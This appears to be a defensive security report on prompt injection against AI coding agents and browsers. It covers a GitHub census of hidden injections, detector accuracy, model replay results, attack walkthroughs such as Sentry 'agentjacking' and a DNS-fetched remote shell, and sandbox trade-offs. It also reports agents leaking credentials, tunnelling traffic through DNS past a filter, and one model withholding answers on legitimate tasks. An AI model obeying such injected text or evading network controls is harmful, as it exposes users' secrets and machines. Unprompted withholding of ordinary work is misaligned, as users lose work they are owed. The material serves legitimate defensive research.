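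Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, because six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an exploit works. Nakibly and Babo count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues could still read the hidden text.

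### Projects that instruct their own agents

Two thirds of the findings were legitimate messages from projects to their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and reads the discussion again. If two agents have claimed the same task, the earlier claim wins. The rate of these legitimate messages in new issues and pull requests rose fivefold between June and September, while the rate of attacks showed no clear trend.

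These messages can closely resemble injections. One project's hidden comment tells its AI reviewer to change a pull request's title immediately, without asking for confirmation, and says that the instruction must be followed unconditionally. A detector that analyzes only the text could reasonably flag it. To establish that such messages were legitimate, Nakibly and Babo checked who wrote them and searched for the code or agent prompt that used them. They dropped 502 messages because they found no such code or prompt.

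An attacker can also forge these messages, because anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same text. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers in ten projects that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a bypassed check. A text detector couldn't tell an exact copy of an approval marker from the original. The receiving software could check who posted the marker, but the researchers didn't test whether it does.

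They found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest was a fake note in a Microsoft repository. The attacker invented the note's format, claimed in it that the issue had already passed review, and instructed the triage agent to let it through.

### Keywords and language models as detectors

The census also tested two ways of finding injections. The first was the keyword search described earlier, in which 116 of 123 candidates were false positives. These included ordinary English, security reports, and 12 tests of software that detects or removes hostile text. When Google searched the web for injections in 2026, most of its initial matches were also harmless text, such as research papers and educational posts about prompt injection.

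Language models did better but still raised many false alarms. After the template check, 1,019 items had the stronger model's "attack" label, but manual review confirmed only 32 of them as attacks. The review confirmed 43 attacks in total, and the model had given the other 11 a different label, for text that steers what an agent writes.

The models therefore raised about 31 false alarms for each attack they labelled correctly, even though, excluding template text, they wrongly labelled only about one in 5,000 of the items with hidden text. This is an example of the base-rate problem, because attacks were so rare that false alarms outnumbered correct detections even at a low false-positive rate. That rate was far lower than most detectors achieve in fixed tests.

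The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they saw only the title, the hidden text and a few facts about the source. Some of their "false" alarms were also real attack text that owners had planted in their own repositories as a test, and a security team might want to know about it. But many commercial detectors receive no more context than these models, and a team that uses one has to review its alarms.

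### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving all 43 to five recent models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and had four simulated tools, including a shell. The researchers recorded the tool calls in the model's first response but didn't execute them. They ran each attack once with the hidden text and once without it.

| Model | Attacks carried out, wholly or partly | No answer returned | Injection pointed out |
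|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out 19% of the attacks, while the other four carried out none. Seven of its eight failures occurred when it was acting as a triage agent. It carried out half of the attempts to forge a verdict and about a fifth of the attempts to steal secrets. This weakness matters because companies tend to choose small, cheap models for agents that run on every new issue.

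Luna also screened the hidden text for the census, which includes only attacks that Luna flagged, so it had flagged all 43. A model can therefore recognise an injection when its only job is to look for one and still obey the same text while doing other work. This is a good argument for a separate detector, even one built on the same model, at least against attacks that nobody has adapted to that detector.

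The Claude models resisted the injections, but Opus 5.5 returned no answer to about half of the items, so it didn't do the legitimate task either. It also returned nothing in six runs where the researchers had removed the hidden text. An outsider could perhaps stop such an agent from processing an issue just by including something that looks like an attack.

### Removing hidden text

With the HTML comments removed, no model carried out any of the attacks, but the method practically guaranteed this result. The census covered only HTML comments in issues and pull requests, so removing them removed every attack it could have found. The researchers also counted an action as obedience only if the same model didn't take it without the hidden text.

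Removing HTML comments is still a sensible measure. It's easy, doesn't require interpreting the text, and would have stopped all 43 of these real attacks. GitHub already does this for its cloud agent, so it would mainly help agents that fetch raw issues themselves. For those agents, a hook that can alter tool results could remove the comments before the model reads them.

But attackers can easily put their instructions elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot agent that used another hidden channel. Attackers can also write the instructions in visible text, as in OpenAI's example of a bug report containing a request for the agent to run a script.

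The filter would also remove the messages that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that agents receive hidden text only from a project's own members and bots. Filtering by author would have removed nearly all of the 30 attacks that came from outsiders. The other 13 came from the repositories' owners, including the account with the 11 bait issues.

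### What the census leaves out

The census covers only public repositories, so it doesn't show how often injections appear in private ones. Private repositories have fewer possible attackers, but a malicious colleague or someone using a compromised account could still plant an injection.

The census also covers only hidden text, so it excludes attacks in visible titles and descriptions. SecurityWeek describes a demonstration in which a visible pull request title alone hijacked an automated security reviewer. The census excludes rule files, source code, commit messages and the output of compromised services too, and some of the most successful attacks in controlled experiments used those routes. One in 3.3 million is therefore a lower bound on the rate of injection attacks on GitHub, and the true rate could be many times higher.

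Even within hidden text, the count may be too low. Manual review removed the language models' false positives but couldn't recover attacks they had missed. The archive also contains only a small share of recent comments, and agents do much of their talking to each other in comments.

The replay only roughly approximated real deployments. The researchers wrote their own short system prompts and judged multi-step attacks on the first step. They recorded one response per attack, so an attack that works one time in ten would usually have failed. The projects' real agents may also use older models or have safeguards that the simulated ones lacked.

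Both researchers work for Radware, a security company that sells protection against prompt injection, so they have a reason to make the threat look large, for instance by counting probable security tests as attacks. Their main reported result, however, is that attacks are rare and that four of five models resisted them all. They also published their findings with a note explaining each label, so others can check the judgments.

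### The open web

Coding agents also read web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. From these and two other sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections.

Nakibly and Babo convert this to about 13 per million pages and call it comparable to the 16 per million they found on GitHub. The figure of 13 is slightly too high, because about 3,300 of the injections came from the two extra sources, not the 1.2 billion addresses. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 injections per million addresses, on 8 pages per million. The similarity to the GitHub rate is probably a coincidence, because the web study looked for particular phrases, visible or hidden, while the GitHub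 study looked for hidden text in any wording.

Attacks that would matter to a coding agent were also a small minority on the web. More than half of the injections were meant to make an AI system produce junk, such as random numbers. Many others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors. Only 157 contained commands, such as one to delete every file on the machine, and 13 were requests for secrets or the system prompt. Together these made up about 1% of the injections.

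Keyword matching worked better here than on GitHub. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 43% of their Common Crawl matches, while the confirmation rate for the GitHub candidates was 6%. The gap is partly because the web study counted notices against AI use as injections. It also automatically accepted any match in a page's HTTP headers, which browsers don't display. GitHub also has unusually many people discussing prompt injection.

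Fifty-four phrase templates covered 95% of the web injections, so a simple filter for those templates would catch nearly everything in this collection. That result is partly circular, because the injections were found by searching for known phrases, which can't find attacks that avoid them.

Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The small models followed 8% of the injections in plain-text pages. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML. HTML shows that an instruction was in a comment or an invisible element, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. A harness that simplifies web pages before the model reads them may therefore make injections more likely to work. However, some of the models' apparent resistance to injections in HTML came from pages that were too long for them to process.

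Malicious injections on the web may be becoming more common. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no overall rate and described most attempts as unsophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also found live attacks on websites, but individual cases don't show how common such attacks are.

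### Results from deployed products

No vendor appears to have published customer results that show how many injection attacks its product stopped and how many false alarms it raised. Such figures may exist privately or in a little-noticed report. The public evidence for these products consists of laboratory tests, feature descriptions and individual cases.

Radware says its protection for AI agents blocked about 95% of indirect injections in tests using AgentDojo and a set of attacks that Radware wrote itself. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian page gave a 99% figure from internal tests but no results from customers.

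The nearest thing to field data comes from CrowdStrike's July white paper on AIDR. On the computers its threat hunters monitor, AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many "detection leads" as people do. A lead is something for an analyst to investigate, and the paper doesn't report how many turned out to be attacks. In the incident it presents as typical, an agent uploaded internal files to a public file-sharing service because that was the easiest way to share them with colleagues. No attacker was involved. Catching such mistakes is useful, but it doesn't show how well the product detects prompt injection.

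An individual customer could hardly produce the missing evidence. If a company's agents read 1,000 public GitHub items a month, at the census rate they would encounter one hidden attack about every 275 years. A year without an incident would therefore be normal with or without a detector. A vendor could pool data from many customers. At the same rate, 100 million items a month would contain about 30 hidden attacks. That would give the vendor some information about recall, the share of attacks its detector catches, if it also searched for the ones the detector missed. To show that the product prevented harm, the vendor would have to replay the blocked attacks against the customers' agents, because many of those attacks would have failed anyway.

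## Incidents and demonstrated attacks

Without field results from deployed products, the remaining evidence comes from individual cases. One successful attack proves that a stranger's text can cause a command to run on a developer's machine. It doesn't show how many attackers do this, because researchers choose which attacks to publish and seldom write up failed ones. It is also little evidence of how often security products would stop the attack, because none of the researchers in the cases below appears to have run a named AIDR product during the tests.

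Only the first of the five cases, a tampered version of Amazon's coding assistant, involved a real attacker. The other four are demonstrations. Three are from Mozilla's 0DIN, Tenet Security and LayerX, which all sell AI security products. The other is from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. It doesn't sell a product, but it has an interest in the result because it wants governments to reconsider using AI agents for cyber defence.

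### The tampered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into the official Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system had a GitHub access token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

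Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that when VS Code launched the Amazon Q Developer extension, code that an attacker had added tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker's commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The call failed because the attacker had made a syntax error.

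AWS replaced the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using 1.84.0. It first said that someone had "attempted" a code change and that the issue hadn't affected end users. Two days later, AWS updated its bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. Both accounts are consistent with nobody losing data, but a customer who read only the first might not have realised that the code was on their machine.

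In this attack, a program that the developer trusted would have submitted the hostile text as a prompt, whereas in the example of issue 123 the agent reads the hostile text while working. A product that inspects prompts could therefore have detected this attack at event 1, where the example attack contains nothing suspicious. A prompt to wipe someone's files and cloud account is also fairly conspicuous. But the product would have needed to support Amazon Q's command-line agent, and a browser extension would have received nothing.

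An operating-system sensor might have caught the deletions as they began, but some files could already have been gone by then. The sensor was more useful afterwards, because AWS published the digital fingerprint of the bad version, which a security team could use to search its machines for copies.

The best opportunity to detect the malicious code was before the release, when it was in a public repository and a person or program checking the change could have read it. None of the sensor positions covers a vendor's release process.

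AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw in the same family of products that required no prompt. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The model played no part in running them, so a prompt injection detector would have had no text to analyze.

### A repository that fetches its payload later

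In June 2026, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, showed how a plain-looking repository could give an attacker control of a developer's machine. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The attack then went as follows:

1. Claude Code read the setup instructions and installed the project's requirements.
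2. It tried to use the program, which stopped with an error message saying that the user had to initialise it first.
3. Claude Code ran the initialisation command from the message.
4. That command started a script, which looked up a text record in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses.
5. The script ran the contents of the record as a command, which opened a connection to the attacker's server and let the attacker type commands on the developer's machine.

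The developer's terminal showed only two routine setup messages. The attacker could change the final command at any time by editing the DNS record, without touching the repository.

The repository contained a short script that would run whatever text a stranger's DNS record returned. Few legitimate projects need to do that, and a scanner could flag it without knowing what the record contained. Hall and Engelbrecht say that no scanner would ever catch the attack and that static analysis would find only a DNS lookup, but the instruction to run the result is in the same script. They also say the repository contained no malicious code. The final command was stored elsewhere, so that claim depends on whether the script itself counts as malicious.

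The hooks in CrowdStrike's collector would have received less. Before step 3, they would have received an initialisation command that looked normal. They would probably have missed the error message that prompted this command, because the message came from a failed command. They would have received the script's contents only if Claude had opened the script first, and in Hall and Engelbrecht's account Claude never evaluated what the script would do. An API gateway would have received the error message, but nothing about the message was suspicious, since many real programs ask for the same kind of setup.

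An operating-system sensor had the best chance of detecting this attack, because it could have observed a setup script starting a command shell and connecting it to an outside server. That is unusual for an installer and a familiar sign of a break-in. Hall and Engelbrecht list what would be visible to static analysis, network monitoring and the agent, but omit endpoint software. They also consider only the DNS lookup when discussing network monitoring. The attacker still needed a lasting connection to a server they controlled, which a firewall could have logged or blocked.

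A developer who followed the same instructions by hand would also have been compromised, so the demonstration is partly about ordinary malware. Claude Code followed the steps without questioning the script. Hall and Engelbrecht don't give the model, the permission mode or the number of attempts, so it's hard to judge how reliably the attack works. They also don't report a response from Anthropic.

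The researchers recommend that agents show developers what a setup command will run, including scripts and anything those scripts download. 0DIN advertises a vulnerability scanner alongside the post, but the researchers don't test whether it would have found this repository.

### A hidden program in a security review

The AI Now Institute's "Friendly Fire" demonstration targeted developers who were trying to be careful. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and then asked coding agents to test the copy's security.

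A short note in the README recommended running a security script before proposing changes to the project. The script mentioned several well-known code checkers but also launched a hidden program. Milanov and Khlaaf expected Claude Code to be wary of a compiled program, whose contents people can't easily read. So they put harmless source code with a matching name next to it and copied pieces of text from that source into the program. When Claude Code inspected the program, it found the matching text and concluded that the program and the source code belonged together.

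The agents ran the program without asking for approval. The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other three models. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source, but both still ran it.

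The agents were running in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, which approve most commands automatically. Both modes were optional when the AI Now Institute published its report on 8 July, but auto mode became the default in most Claude Code plans a month later. A user in a stricter mode would have had to approve the command, though a request to run a security checker during a security review might not have raised much suspicion.

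Auto mode's classifier can compare a command with the developer's request. In this attack, that comparison probably helped the attacker, because the developer had asked for security testing and the command looked like part of it. A third-party product that checks whether an action fits the request could make the same mistake.

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also found no prompt injection attempts when Milanov and Khlaaf asked them directly whether the code contained any. The README made a recommendation that could have appeared in any project, and had no instruction to ignore anything or keep anything secret. In another library, Claude Code had stopped a much blunter injection that told agents to delete the library's tests and code.

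The Hacker News (2026) suggests watching for an agent that runs a script or program only because a README or other document told it to. Hooks are well placed to do this because they could receive the README and the script when the agent reads them, and later the command that runs the script. But a product would have to connect these events, and it would still flag many legitimate projects whose READMEs tell people to run a test script.

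If Opus 4.8 remarked that the program didn't match its source and then asked to run it, the contradiction would have been another clue and a good reason to stop. A gateway, which receives the model's output, could catch this if the remark was in the model's answer, but CrowdStrike's Claude Code collector would have received only the command.

At the operating-system level, the warning sign was an unfamiliar program starting from a project folder. A rule allowing only known programs would have blocked it, but such a rule is hard to apply to developers, who compile new programs all the time. The demonstration ended as soon as the program ran. The program didn't steal anything or try to take over more of the system, either of which would have given endpoint software more to detect.

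Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. They informed both companies, whose disclosure policies didn't cover this type of attack, and they report no reply. The Hacker News found no reports of anyone using the technique in a real attack.

The paper also argues that model improvements can't fix the problem. One attack that worked on four models is good evidence that they shared a weakness, but it doesn't show that every future model will have it. The tests also didn't include Claude Opus 5, which did much better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own tests.

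Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes an outside expert, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, who agrees with the researchers about the models but draws a narrower conclusion. Mahammadli blames a setup that gives one agent untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. On that view, agents can still do security reviews if companies keep those three things separate.

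### Fake error reports in Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Each site sends its reports using a key that is public by design, and anyone can find it in the site's code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can use the key to submit a false report. Tenet calls the attack "agentjacking".

The attacker formats part of the error report to look like Sentry's advice on resolving the error. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the project's open Sentry issues, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the advice as genuine and runs the attacker's package with the developer's privileges. The package could then send access keys and other secrets to the attacker.

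An attacker needs only a public key to carry out Tenet's attack, whereas the attacker in Fu and colleagues' error-message experiment controlled a whole service. Many more people could therefore use Tenet's attack, provided the developer has connected an agent to Sentry.

Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets and had an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster doesn't say whether the 85% refers to targets, agents or individual attempts. According to CPO Magazine, some of the successful tests were at Fortune 500 companies, and it's unclear whether criminals have used the technique.

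Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would let an attacker send them false reports. Many of these organisations may not use coding agents with Sentry, so multiplying 2,388 by 85% would not give a sound estimate of how many an attacker could compromise.

Tenet makes the strongest claim about detection in the five reports, calling the attack "invisible to every security control". The Next Web's *Agentjacking* lists the controls the attack is supposed to evade: endpoint detection and response (EDR), firewalls, VPNs and identity management, which determines who may access what. These are product categories, and neither The Next Web nor Muncaster names a product that Tenet tested. Tenet argues that the developer's agent has permission to take each step, so there is nothing malicious to detect.

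The argument works well for identity management and VPNs, because the agent uses the developer's legitimate access. It is weaker for the others. An EDR product could record the new package starting and reading secrets, even if it raised no alert. A firewall that allowed connections only to approved servers could stop the package from sending them out. "Invisible" seems to mean that typical products wouldn't raise an alarm. That is plausible, but it depends on the products' rules and settings as much as on their position.

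The list also omits the products best placed to inspect the text. An MCP proxy, or a hook that runs after the MCP tool returns, would receive the false report before the model did. A gateway would receive it with the next request to the model. Any of the three could block the report if its detector classified advice to install an unfamiliar package as an attack. That would be difficult, because real fixes often involve installing packages and the attacker has copied Sentry's format. Checking the package's age and author might work better than checking the wording.

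Forkast quotes Tenet as saying that agents ran the attacker's code even when their detailed system prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that a general warning barely protected Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter for one string in Tenet's attack. An attacker could get around that filter by changing the string, so the filter mainly stops people who copy the published version.

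Tenet concludes that only a runtime control, which acts while the agent is deciding what to do, can catch the attack. Tenet sells such a control. Its platform simulates an agent's likely next steps and intervenes if they look risky. It launched on 17 June, about a week after the agentjacking report (SiliconANGLE, *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, 2026). Tenet has also released free security settings for Claude Code and Cursor, which Forkast says limit the damage from an attack but don't eliminate prompt injection.

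Tenet has since described another attack, in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, that uses a company's own agents to reroute its email and web traffic around the firewall. Tenet again says that defenders can't receive a warning because the agents already have the access they need.

### A game that fools AI browsers

An AI browser includes an agent that can read pages, click links and fill in forms for the user. On 29 June 2026, LayerX published an attack on five AI browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The attack stole credentials from a code repository and took place where a browser sensor could observe it, although none of these products is a terminal coding agent.

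The user visits the attacker's web page and asks the agent to win a puzzle game. The game rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the agent works out that normal rules don't apply. It then receives an instruction to visit another address and copy the text there. That address redirects to a GitHub repository belonging to the user's employer, where the user is already logged in. The agent copies login credentials from a file and submits them to the game to finish the puzzle.

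LayerX named the attack "BioShocking", after a video game whose main character obeys a trigger phrase. All six agents disclosed the credentials. The test repository contained the credentials in plain text, and LayerX doesn't report how many times it tried each agent.

The same-origin policy in browsers normally prevents one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent can get around it by reading text on one site and typing it into another. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven AI browsers and found that how agents interacted with the policy varied by browser.

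A browser extension is well placed to detect this attack because the game, the redirect and the stolen text all pass through the browser. The game page would be hard to identify as malicious from its text, since a puzzle with strange rules is harmless and the instruction to copy something doesn't mention GitHub or passwords. The final step is easier to catch because a login credential is leaving the employer's repository for an unfamiliar website. A product built to stop employees from pasting secrets could look for the same thing when an agent does it. The attacker could respond by having the agent encode the credential first.

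An existing extension might not make that check. CrowdStrike's extension reads prompts only on supported AI sites, which wouldn't include the puzzle page, and its Falcon version isn't available for the five separate browsers. A company could use such a product to block unknown sites, which would stop the attack without analysing the game.

LayerX promises in *AI Browser Protection* that its browser security product will block threats to AI browsers instantly, but the researchers didn't publish a test of the product against their own attack.

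LayerX reported the problem to Perplexity, which makes Comet, on 20 October 2025, and to OpenAI and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma ten days later. LayerX lists OpenAI's case as fixed and Perplexity's as "closed / ignored", and says the other three never responded. It told Anthropic in January 2026 and lists the result as "patch failed", without explaining what Anthropic changed or how the patch failed.

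Some of the results were therefore about eight months old when LayerX published them. At least one product, Atlas, had already been fixed, so the count of six vulnerable products doesn't reflect what users faced in June.

### What each sensor could have received

The Amazon Q attack included a request to delete files, and the LayerX attack sent out a credential, both fairly obvious signs for a detector to find. In the 0DIN, AI Now and Tenet cases, both the instruction and the agent's command resembled normal development work, so a hook or gateway could have received the relevant text and still let it through. The clearest evidence in those cases was what the attacker's code did after it started, which only the operating-system sensor could observe.

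The table assumes that each product supports the agent in question and inspects everything it can. The Amazon Q row describes what would have happened if the attacker's code had worked.

| Case | Browser extension | API gateway | MCP proxy | Hooks | Operating-system sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Nothing | The attacker's prompt and the resulting commands | Nothing | The attacker's prompt and the resulting commands | The deletion of local files |
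| 0DIN | Nothing | Setup instructions, error message and setup command | Nothing | Setup instructions and setup command | The script's behaviour and the connection to the attacker |
| AI Now Institute | Nothing | README, script and command | Nothing | README, script and command | The hidden program starting |
| Tenet Security | Nothing | False report and command | False report | False report and command | The package running and its connections |
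| LayerX | Game page, redirect and departing credential | Nothing, unless the browser lets the company route its AI traffic | Nothing | Nothing, unless the browser offers them | The browser's connections, but not their contents |

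## Controls on what the agent can do

A company can also assume that the model will sometimes follow a hostile instruction and limit the damage when it does. It can run the agent where it can't read the access token, or where the attacker's program can't reach the attacker's server. Neither measure requires anyone to recognise the hidden comment in issue 123 as an attack. These controls also have drawbacks and can fail, and some still depend on a person or a model judging correctly.

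### What NVIDIA calls mandatory

NVIDIA has an AI Red Team, a group that tests AI systems by attacking them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the team considers mandatory for coding agents:

- Block network connections except to known-good locations. Otherwise an attacker can send out files or open a remote shell, which lets them type commands on the developer's machine.
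- Block writes outside the project folder. Some files there run automatically, such as `~/.zshrc`, so an attacker who changes one can run code later, outside the agent's restrictions.
- Block changes to the agent's own configuration files, even inside the project. These files can define hooks and MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox, and a poisoned one can affect everyone who copies the project.

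NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because it can apply them to every child process, so a script like `./reproduce.sh` can't escape them by launching another program.

Blocking reads outside the project and keeping passwords and keys away from the agent are only recommended controls. Ranking them below the network limit makes sense if that limit holds, because an attacker can't use a stolen token until it leaves the machine. If the limit fails, the attacker could obtain any token the agent can read.

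Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company's Cowork product protects credentials. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a limited, separately revocable token for that session. An agent can still misuse the access it has. If it has permission to publish packages, an attacker may be able to make it publish a malicious one without learning the password.

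### Sandboxes in practice

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project, but blocks network connections by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so it can save developers time.

Developers have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compared the source code of eleven coding agents in July. Anthropic doesn't support the sandbox directly on Windows, where developers have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux environment. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a careless approval can get a command past the sandbox.

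*Harness Engineering* rates Codex's sandbox as the most serious investment among the eleven agents. Codex keeps its configuration folders read-only even when the agent is allowed to edit everything around them, which is similar to NVIDIA's third control. At least one other agent, Mistral Vibe, had no sandbox.

A list of protected files can still omit an important one. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a test in which Codex created a settings file that redirected Python's package installer to an attacker's server. The file was inside the project, where Codex was allowed to write, so the sandbox did not block it.

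Some flaws have let attackers act before the protections started. Anthropic received three reports of this kind for Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Anthropic now has Claude Code wait for the developer to agree before loading such settings. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists a related flaw, since patched, that could leak Anthropic API keys before the developer was asked about trust.

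Rashidi also describes the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, where contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed the agent's permission checks turned off. These cases show that the boundaries can be broken, but not how often real attackers break them.

### Leaks through permitted connections

The best argument for egress control comes from an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude carried out those instructions in 24 of 25 attempts.

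Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation, because the instruction came from the user and a classifier that checks the user's intent would detect nothing unusual. That may be too strong, since by August Anthropic had added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that its auto mode classifier is designed never to approve. Still, a network block would work however convincing the prompt was.

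A network block works only if the permitted destinations are safe. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, so its egress control allowed that address. An outside researcher demonstrated an attack in which a malicious file contained the attacker's API key and instructions for Claude to upload the user's files with it. The files went to the permitted address but ended up in the attacker's account.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. The company now treats permitting an address as permitting everything an agent can do there, so a long list of permitted sites is much harder to check than it looks.

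A network filter can also miss some types of traffic. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites an OpenAI report from September about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS lookups, which the filter didn't cover. No attacker was involved. NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to trusted servers, but those servers also need to block suspicious lookups, or they may pass the hidden data on.

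### The cost in completed tasks

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such restrictions hinder coding agents. They ran 12 models in coding harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 domains and the harness vendor's own domains, made most of the file system read-only, and removed administrator rights.

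Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose 167%. When the policy blocked them, the agents rarely stopped. They usually tried another way, such as building a tool from source code, and then ran out of time or produced a wrong answer.

These figures probably overstate how much NVIDIA's mandatory controls hinder ordinary work. The policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, removing administrator rights alone lowered average success from 72.5% to 66.9%. The network and file restrictions, together with some further limits on privileges, lowered it another 1.8 points, to 65.1%. A developer whose agent already runs without administrator rights might therefore lose little.

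The losses were also concentrated in 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy. Success on those fell by 15.8 points, compared with 2 points on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. A company could check its own common tasks this way before adopting a policy. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test whether their policy stopped any attacks.

### Human approval

Asking the developer before each risky action takes time and works poorly when there are many requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but most commands are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly. The study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers refused about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they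 may have been less careful than usual.

Many developers bypass some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than closer attention, but the difference supports saving approval requests for rare, serious actions. NVIDIA also recommends this. Under its scheme, ordinary edits in the project need no approval, unusual actions need it every time, and nobody can approve access to the most sensitive files.

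As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the classifier that replaces most approvals in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. Hostile text in those files or pages therefore can't reach the classifier directly.

In tests of an early version, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. It is still a detector, so an attacker can search for actions it misses. It also doesn't check edits to files inside the project.

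### Fixed rules

A hook can enforce fixed rules without a classifier. The simplest rule is a list of forbidden commands, but these lists are weak. Rashidi describes an automated test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were open to at least one bypass, depending on the type of bypass.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) compared fixed rules with several other defences. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, fixed real GitHub issues while facing 340 attacks with goals such as deleting system files or stealing credentials. Some attacks put a command in the task description, and others hid it in a tool, a script or the project's tests.

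| Defence | Attacks that took effect | Tasks completed with no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | Not applicable |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, a detector on tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel, which stops programs after a suspicious event | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer, fixed rules only | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
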